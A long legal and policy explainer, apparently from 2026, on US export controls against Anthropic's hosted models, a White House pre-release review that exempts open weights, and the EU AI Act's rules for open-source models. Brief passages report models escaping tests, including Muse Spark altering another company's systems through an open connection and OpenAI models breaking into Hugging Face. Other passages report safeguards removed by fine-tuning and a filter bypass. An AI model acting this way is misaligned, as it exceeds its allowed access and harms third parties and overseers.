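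The letter never told Anthropic to cut off Americans, so Legion had to show that the government, not Anthropic, caused its loss. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's argument that Anthropic acted only under threat of enforcement. Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff must generally prove that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they made a bad decision.

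Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling or dismissal has been publicly reported since. The government could ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot because the order Legion wants vacated is no longer in force. Legion could reply that Commerce could still send another such letter, and courts sometimes refuse to dismiss a case for that reason.

### The "is informed" letter and the provisions it cited

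The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out what Americans need a licence to send abroad. The bureau normally changes these rules through a public process, but it can skip that process by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The letter tells the company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

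Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It fits the order poorly because the order applied to foreign nationals of every country and named no military-intelligence use. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A frontier model plausibly meets that description, but Commerce still had to show that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it.

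The letter relied on two meanings of "export". The ordinary one is sending or taking something out of the United States. The other is a "deemed export", which happens inside the country when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. If an American company shows controlled turbine designs to an Indian engineer at its Ohio office, this counts as an export to India. U.S. citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

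### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether this exchange is a release, citing the bureau's past positions. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

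The essay's closest comparison is with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. If giving someone an entire program in object code is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why giving them a single answer from a model would be.

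Rozenshtein adds that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cover foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Its passage suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access, although a bill passed by one chamber is weak evidence of what an older statute means.

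Commerce had a much stronger case for restricting Anthropic's own foreign staff, because model weights are the technology itself. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay consider access to weights a natural subject for export control. An order limited to weights would not have affected customers, but it would have denied access to foreign employees who work directly on the model. Rozenshtein warns that these might include the researchers needed to repair its safeguards.

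### The best case for the government

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless calls the government's case persuasive. Export law has long covered intangible technology, and if officials believe that a bypass could give foreigners a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This argument justifies acting quickly and broadly, but Loveless assumes that access was an export.

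Commerce could fill that gap by citing distillation, because a foreign laboratory that queries a model on a huge scale may eventually obtain much of what the weights contain. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the possibility of slowly reconstructing source code from object code has never made object code a controlled release. Distillation is arguably more practical than reconstructing source code, so the comparison is not decisive. But the distillation theory depends on mass querying, so it offers weak support for an order that also barred a tourist from asking a single question.

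Rozenshtein's theory concerns individual outputs. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software could itself be controlled technology, and a foreign user who read it would certainly have received it. Just Security likewise published an analysis concluding that frontier models can probably generate export-controlled information, but that the rules suit single transfers between known parties better than unlimited answers to anonymous users.

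The essay in the Harvard Law Review finds two weaknesses in applying this theory to the June order. The letter named the models but not any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. And answers a model has not yet produced are at most potential access, which the bureau has said is not a release. Rozenshtein also recognises that concern about some answers does not by itself justify banning all of them. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous ones, so on this theory the order's legality depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's bypass.

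Other statutes would not obviously have worked better. The Treasury can use its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services, as it already does for Russia, but those powers do not cover "informational materials". A 2019 emergency order on communications technology was designed for imports from foreign adversaries. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the legal basis of the June order was novel and uncertain, but does not say that a court would have struck it down.

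### The same rules applied to published weights

If Amazon had found this weakness in a model that anyone could download, Commerce could not have responded in the same way. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, the export regulations do not apply to published technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and share generally qualify, so posting them can take them outside the regulations. A licence that forbade sharing the weights might keep them within the regulations, but that would do little to retrieve copies already abroad.

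The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that § 734.7 might have helped Anthropic. If answering prompts releases the model's technology, Anthropic had already released Fable 5's technology to hundreds of millions of people, which resembles publication. Commerce could answer that those people received only the model's replies, but this would undermine its claim that access is a release. The argument is less useful for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

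The one American rule written specifically for weights, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, kept the same distinction. It created a control classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As the law firm King & Spalding explained, it excluded open-weight models of any size. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a large enough closed model to many foreign data centres, while a competitor could have published equally powerful weights worldwide without one. The exclusion had little immediate effect, since even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, was well below the threshold.

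In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it had stifled American innovation. According to Reddie, the 4E091 requirements still exist but are not enforced. Even in full force, they would have been an awkward basis for the June order because they controlled a model's weights, not conversations with it.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The regulations suggest some candidates. Before publication, the weights are ordinary unpublished technology, and Commerce could require a licence before a developer shared them with foreign partners or staff. After publication, the government can still control the chips that run large models, because they are physical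 goods. This gives it some influence over who can use the biggest models, but as Hedlin points out, other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device. If a business modifies a public model and keeps the new version private, the exclusion for published technology no longer protects that version.

Export controls could also target cloud companies that run open models for foreign customers, but current law treats their work as a service. The Remote Access Security Act would change this only for technology that is already controlled, and published weights are not. Commerce could try to narrow the exclusion for published material, as it did in 2020 for certain computer files for making guns, which remain under export control even when someone posts them online. Doing the same for open-weight models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them. Another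 analysis in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy what makes the models open.

Export law also barely applies to foreign models. The most capable open-weight models that Hedlin lists all come from China, and American export rules mainly restrict what leaves the United States or derives from American technology. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for download the day after the order against Anthropic. GLM-5.2 was less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, but by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability was comparable to that of Mythos 5. Measures aimed at imports or foreign companies, such as the proposed sanctions on Chinese developers, rely on other laws. China has also proposed its own export rules.

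Commerce could thus shut off a hosted model within hours, on a doubtful legal theory, but it has no comparable power over a downloadable model of about equal ability. The journalist Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, argues that an American ban on published weights would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, since criminals abroad would download them anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only people who obey them. A ban that stops most people may still reduce harm, but the comparison with guns is weaker for a file that anyone can copy for free.

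### The free-speech reply

Defenders of the exclusion can reply that this difference is deliberate. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, § 734.7 reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information, as does the exception for informational materials in sanctions law. On this view, the government may require licenses for private transfers of technology but should not decide what people may publish, and weak control over open weights is a drawback of that freedom.

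The argument has some support from the courts. In the 1990s the US government required licences to post encryption software on the internet. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that those rules unlawfully restrained speech, but it later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but allowed judges to consider what the code does when assessing the government's interest in restricting it. Both cases concerned code that programmers write and read. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way, so a court might treat them more like a machine than a text.

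Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship systems to provide a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, and to place the burden of proof on the censor. Export licensing offers much less protection, in part because Congress restricted court review of decisions under the 2018 Act. Such protections could also matter for closed models, since Legion argues in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

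## The White House review of new models and its exemption for open weights

The White House had already announced a milder procedure for dangerous models when the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The framework for carrying out the order is unpublished, but people familiar with it say it covers leading proprietary American models and exempts American open-weight ones.

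### What the order provides

The review covers only the danger of hacking. Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser.

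A capability benchmark can catch a dangerous model trained with little compute, which a training-compute threshold would miss, but developers cannot check their own models against a secret benchmark. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objects that most lab staff have no security clearance, so researchers would not know whether the order covered the model they were training. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask the government about a model still in development.

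A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It also works with officials to choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. If a developer wanted banks and power companies to have a model on 1 October, the government could examine it from 1 September, and the public might get it some weeks after the banks did. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes them as 30 days of access before public release. The order does not define "trusted partners". *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers keep substantial control over when the period begins, or whether it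 begins at all.

Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only rules out using section 3 as the authority for a licence, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Commerce could therefore still use export controls, as it did ten days later. Defense One read the clause more broadly than its wording supports, taking it to mean that agencies may not impose such a requirement. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

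Nothing in section 3 distinguishes open models from closed ones. The exemption for open weights came later, with the framework.

### What changed from the May draft

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). David Sacks, who later defended the action against Fable 5, had called the president that morning. He reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review could effectively become licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead.

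The version Trump signed cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Loring and colleagues, lawyers at Jones Walker, call this the one change that matters. Defense One noted a smaller change, that the Commerce Secretary must now work through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI. It also presented the licensing clause as part of the new version, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had already quoted it from the leaked draft.

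Loring and colleagues infer from the cut that officials saw the review more as a hindrance to competitiveness than as a safeguard. The shorter period also has the practical advantage that fewer reviews overlap. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources for 90-day reviews, and cited a recent three-month span in which developers had released six models. With a 90-day period, all six could have been under review at once.

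### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it with a group of large technology companies the next day. The public knows its contents only from reporters' anonymous sources.

The fullest account, the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), reports that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It would probably apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not to Meta or SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Ramkumar's sources warned that companies and officials could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Three people also told POLITICO that the framework would not apply to open-weight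 models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

The accounts differ on whether the exemption covers Chinese models. Ramkumar describes an exemption for open models made by American companies. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe one for open models without separating American from Chinese ones, and MacCarthy reads the exemption as including the Chinese models that many American businesses use. The difference has little effect on the review itself, because a framework limited to American models leaves out Chinese ones whether or not it formally exempts them. It could matter if the government later restricted Chinese models by other means, because a general exemption would make that harder to explain.

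Without the text, outsiders also cannot tell whether an American open model would lose its exemption if it suddenly became much better at hacking. Dahlkamp and colleagues observed in August that open models did not yet match the best American products, which may be one reason officials exempted them. That reason has weakened since the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Kimi is Chinese and the best American open-weight model is further behind.

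The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. Adding Google fits the scope that Ramkumar described, so it does not suggest that the White House had widened the rules. Curi mentions no change to the exemption.

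### Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2

Meta's Muse Spark shows the effect of the exemption. Version 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a test, is closed and went on sale in July, before officials had finished the framework. In August, Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. If Meta had released both versions under the finished rules, the exemption would have applied only to version 1.2.

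If neither version had state-of-the-art hacking abilities, the government would not ask to examine either. If both did, officials would expect up to 30 days to examine version 1.1 before Meta's partners received it, but Meta could upload version 1.2 without showing it to the government. The exemption thus removes the review where a mistake would be harder to undo.

MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to excuse version 1.2 from testing that version 1.1 would need just because Meta plans to publish the weights. But the example is not that clear-cut, because version 1.1 might have been below the threshold. A review might also have missed the fault, because the order calls for a benchmark of what a model can do, while the incident concerned what Muse Spark did on its own when a tester left an internet connection open.

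Deciding when a model counts as open is also difficult. A company might sell access to a model for months before publishing its weights. If a promise to publish the weights were enough for the exemption, a developer could avoid the review by making that promise. It is not publicly known whether the framework prevents this.

### The arguments over including open models

MacCarthy regards publishing weights as a business decision that should not change the precautions a developer must take. Open and closed models both carry foreseeable risks in ordinary use. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the newly formed Little Tech Association and Nvidia, which sells chips and publishes open-weight models. The campaign opposed proposals from some officials to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees with the campaigners that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but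 denies that this justifies exempting them from safety reviews.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that criminals could use a different version of the model from the one the government tests. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy responds that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out.

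A better answer is that the order's benchmark is supposed to measure hacking ability, which testers can measure with the safeguards switched off. They would then be testing something close to what a criminal would have. Later fine-tuning could still add skills that the tested version lacked, so a pass would not be permanent. Yoon's example would fall outside the review anyway, because the benchmark does not cover biology.

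The government can still test an open model once it is public, but only a review before publication would give the developer time to strengthen the safeguards or, if the results were bad enough, cancel the release.

Delay is a more practical objection. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, accepted that laboratories taking part in a 90-day review would release their models later than those that did not. Even a 30-day delay would be expensive for a small company with a single product. But few small companies make models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, so the threshold should already exempt most of them. A blanket exemption for open weights also benefits Nvidia and Meta, which have enough money to wait. An exemption based on company size would help small developers more precisely.

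Competition with China is probably the best reason for the exemption. By Raschka's measure in December, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the proprietary frontier than the best Chinese one. If a review delayed the American model by a full 30 days, that difference would grow by more than a third. The real delay could be shorter because a developer could run its own final tests during the review.

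MacCarthy would remove the disadvantage by requiring every model, open or closed, domestic or foreign, to comply with American safety rules before it can enter the American market. MacCarthy argues that this would also give the United States more leverage in safety talks with China, leverage it loses by exempting open models in advance. The proposal would need legislation, since a voluntary review cannot keep a model off the market. It might also have less influence on a Chinese developer that gives its weights away than on one with American customers to lose.

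### Why a voluntary review may bind in practice

A developer can legally ignore the review. Loring and colleagues write that it lacks "the ability to say no", which they say separates oversight from observation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

Companies have nonetheless treated the process as hard to avoid. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest group of models while the administration finished the framework. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns. Commerce manages the reviews, according to Curi. MacCarthy calls the scheme "voluntary in name only" because a company that declines a review is dealing with the department that stopped Anthropic's models in June.

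Companies may take part in the review without feeling threatened. Anthropic called the executive order "an important step" within hours of its signing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the government test their models. Loring and colleagues expect the scheme to attract developers that already run their own evaluations and to have less effect on those that compete on speed. A refusal by a leading developer would be a much better test of how voluntary the review is.

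The threat would have less force against an open-weight developer, because Commerce would have to use its export powers before the upload. It would also affect some companies more than others. Nvidia needs export licences for some of its chips, so it has reason to cooperate regardless of the rules for models, but a small developer that sells nothing abroad has less to fear. Simply deleting the exemption might therefore bring some open-weight developers into the review but leave others free to decline.

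### The objection to secret rules

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories from the left and the right, including Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. They accept that officials may need to withhold parts for security or confidentiality, but want the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argue that sharing the rules with only the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories, and could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the largest laboratories' models.

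This complaint has a fairly good factual basis. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the White House previewed the framework with a select group of technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source ones out of its discussions. A small closed developer could therefore approach the threshold without knowing what the government would expect, while OpenAI had heard the rules explained. The complaint is weaker for open-weight developers, which have no review to prepare for if the reports are right. But they cannot confirm that the exemption exists in writing or find out what would end it, which could matter to a company planning an expensive training run.

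The choice of trusted partners could also affect competition. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that a secret benchmark, combined with official influence over who gets early access, would let the government "pick winners and losers". A bank outside the group might have to defend itself against new hacking abilities with no time to prepare. This problem affects AI companies' customers more than their rivals, and it would remain even if every developer had read the framework.

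None of this yet shows that a particular competitor has lost business because of secrecy. The exemption also favours open-weight developers over the large closed ones, which is the opposite of what the coalition fears. In describing the lobbying, MacCarthy names Nvidia, one of the world's largest companies, as a supporter of the exemption.

In August a group of senators also asked the administration to explain, within 30 days, the process and standards it uses to restrict advanced models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) requests an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. In early September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

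### The September accord and the October task force

The White House next turned to another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and its text allows that "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Because the accord applies to companies, it may cover Nvidia's and Meta's work on open models, which the review exempts.

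On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The task force brings together the administration's separate AI projects and has 120 days to make recommendations, so they would be due around the start of February 2027. Scott Kupor, its co-chair, told Curi that it might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, but it was too early to know. He also argued against fixed rules because they could quickly become obsolete.

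The task force could recommend publishing the framework or ending the exemption for open weights, though Kupor proposed neither in that interview. Its members and the officials around it disagree about how much oversight is desirable. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, including the existing reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, are wary of anything that might slow model development or protect the leading companies from competition.

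## The European Union's AI Act and its open-source exemption

The European Union (EU) regulates open models more lightly than proprietary ones under the AI Act of 2024, a published and binding law. The White House also exempts open-weight models, but from a voluntary review and under rules it has not published. Under the Act, an open-source release frees a developer from some paperwork, but the developer of a highly capable model must still test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

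### What a provider owes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are models that can competently do many different tasks. Under the rough test in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model with only about a billion parameters can pass that test, so the category includes many small models.

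The "provider" is whoever develops such a model and puts it on the European market, even for free. Uploading the weights to a public download site counts as putting the model on the market, and the developer, not the site, remains the provider. The Act applies wherever the developer is based, whether in Paris, Beijing or San Francisco.

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, lists four duties:

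- Article 53(1)(a) requires technical documentation of how the provider trained, tested and evaluated the model, which the AI Office can ask to see.
- Article 53(1)(b) requires information for companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand its abilities and limits.
- Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for copyright owners who have opted out of data mining.
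- Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of the content used for training.

Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. A provider that releases its model as open source is exempt from this duty and the first two on the list.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
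| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions has already made it fairly transparent. But these materials reveal little about the training data or about whether the developer respected copyright, so the last two duties in Article 53(1) still apply. The exemption from appointing a representative may matter more than it seems, because it can leave European officials without a local contact for a foreign developer.

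### The conditions for the exemption

A developer qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence is disqualified if, for example, it limits the model to non-commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. The Commission does allow proportionate safety terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to the public, and is more flexible on this point than the Open Source Initiative.

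For a model to qualify for the exemption, its developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and enough information for others to use the model. The developer does not have to publish the training data, so an open-weight model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

The exemption also depends on how the developer makes money. A developer loses it if it charges businesses for the model, even if academics can use it free, or if it offers the model only on its own website, where users must pay or view advertisements. Requiring users to hand over personal data for access usually counts as payment. Optional paid extras, such as technical support or a premium version, are allowed. A company that publishes its weights and also sells access to the same model on its own servers should be able to qualify, because customers can avoid paying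 by running the model themselves.

### Companies that claim the label

Meta has long described its Llama models as open source, but its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and the Commission rejects this kind of clause. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (2026), Cerqueira Da Costa calls such labelling "open-washing" and argues that developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, while regulators lack the tools to check.

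Nobody approves a developer's claim in advance, but anyone can read the licence and check whether the weights are available. Claims about training data and computing power are much harder to verify.

Cerqueira Da Costa also reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data, and treats this gap as a failure to meet the legal definition of open source. But the exemption does not depend on disclosing training data. Developers who don't publish a summary of their training data may breach a separate duty that applies to both open and closed models. For models released before 2 August 2025, they have until August 2027 to comply.

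The Act does not define open-source AI. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that this encourages "openish" releases, which use the label without offering the full freedoms. The Commission's guidelines leave less room for such releases, although they do not bind providers and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. A company gains little by falsely calling its model open-source. It avoids writing some documents and perhaps appointing a representative, but not safety testing, which the Act requires only of models with systemic risk.

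### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

A model has "systemic risk" under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The provider then owes every duty in the table, whatever the model's licence. Publishing weights helps outsiders understand how a model works, but it doesn't make the model less useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

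A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards. That standard rises as models improve, so Meta could plausibly argue that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024 that is above the threshold, no longer belongs in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. This matters for open weights because Epoch AI estimates that several strong open models are below 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer that distils another company's model doesn't have to count the computing power used to train the original, but it must generally count what it uses to generate private training data.

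Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and they may learn this before training starts. Officials should therefore hear about a large open-weight model before its release.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model and its computers against cyberattack; and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

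Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental-rights law. The Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, such as the model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

An open-weight provider can test its model before release as well as any other provider can. It is less able to report incidents, because it may never hear about them, and protecting the weights from theft has little point once they are published. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor. The Code encourages developers of these models to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that will use them.

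### When someone who alters a model becomes its provider

A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission considers a change significant if it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

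Few modifications come near meeting the one-third test. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so a modifier would need to use about 1.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning it on a million tokens would take roughly 2.2 × 10^17, about one five-millionth of that. Yet Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with only ten examples, for under 20 cents, a change far too small to meet the test.

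The Commission could reply that the one-third figure is only indicative, and that removing safeguards may significantly change a model's systemic risk even if it takes little computing power. But that would fit badly with the Commission's stated aim. A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that businesses making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

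A modifier that becomes a provider needs to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the Article 55 duties for the new version.

A company can also become the provider without altering the model. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its release and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the Commission treats that company as the provider. Cerqueira Da Costa writes that Meta declined to release some of its Llama models in the EU, but that Europeans could easily get them elsewhere.

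### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can now demand information and documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model and, if the model is closed, require the developer to provide access to it.

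Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 93* calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry one out. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider. If the provider makes promises in those talks, the Commission can make them binding.

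The European Commission's *Article 101* text sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A small open-weight developer could in theory face a fine larger than its annual revenue, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them.

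### What "recall" could mean for copied weights

The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not separately for models. According to AGORA's copy of the *EU AI Act*, withdrawal means any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it.

A closed model fits these definitions well. If the Commission asked OpenAI to recall one, OpenAI could block it for European customers the same day. To withdraw an open-weight model, its developer could delete the files from its own page, ask Hugging Face to remove other copies, and stop selling access on its own servers. For a recall, the developer could ask cloud companies to stop running the model, and could publish a warning to everyone else. These steps would not disable private copies, and returning a file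 achieves nothing if the user keeps a duplicate. The developer might also be unable to withdraw permission to use the model, since Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, grants expressly irrevocable rights to users who follow its terms.

Both definitions refer to a measure's aim, so a measure can count as a recall even if it does not retrieve every copy. The Commission may request only measures that are "necessary and appropriate", and it would struggle to justify fining a company for failing to do something impossible. A realistic request would probably list steps within the developer's power, with deadlines. However, Article 93 applies to providers, so it would not by itself oblige a cloud company or an ordinary user to delete anything. For open weights, the power is much more useful before release, when the Commission could ask a developer to restrict a model before uploading it.

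### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

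*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of requests, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had not published training summaries. Open-source developers must publish those summaries too, so some of them may have received requests.

The Commission became more outspoken after the summer's test escapes. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October Virkkunen revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and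 Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests followed the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, which could exempt the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was also involved. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI's models got out by accident. The argument for coverage is that Article 55 requires providers to address risks that arise from a model's development, and the Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training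 run.

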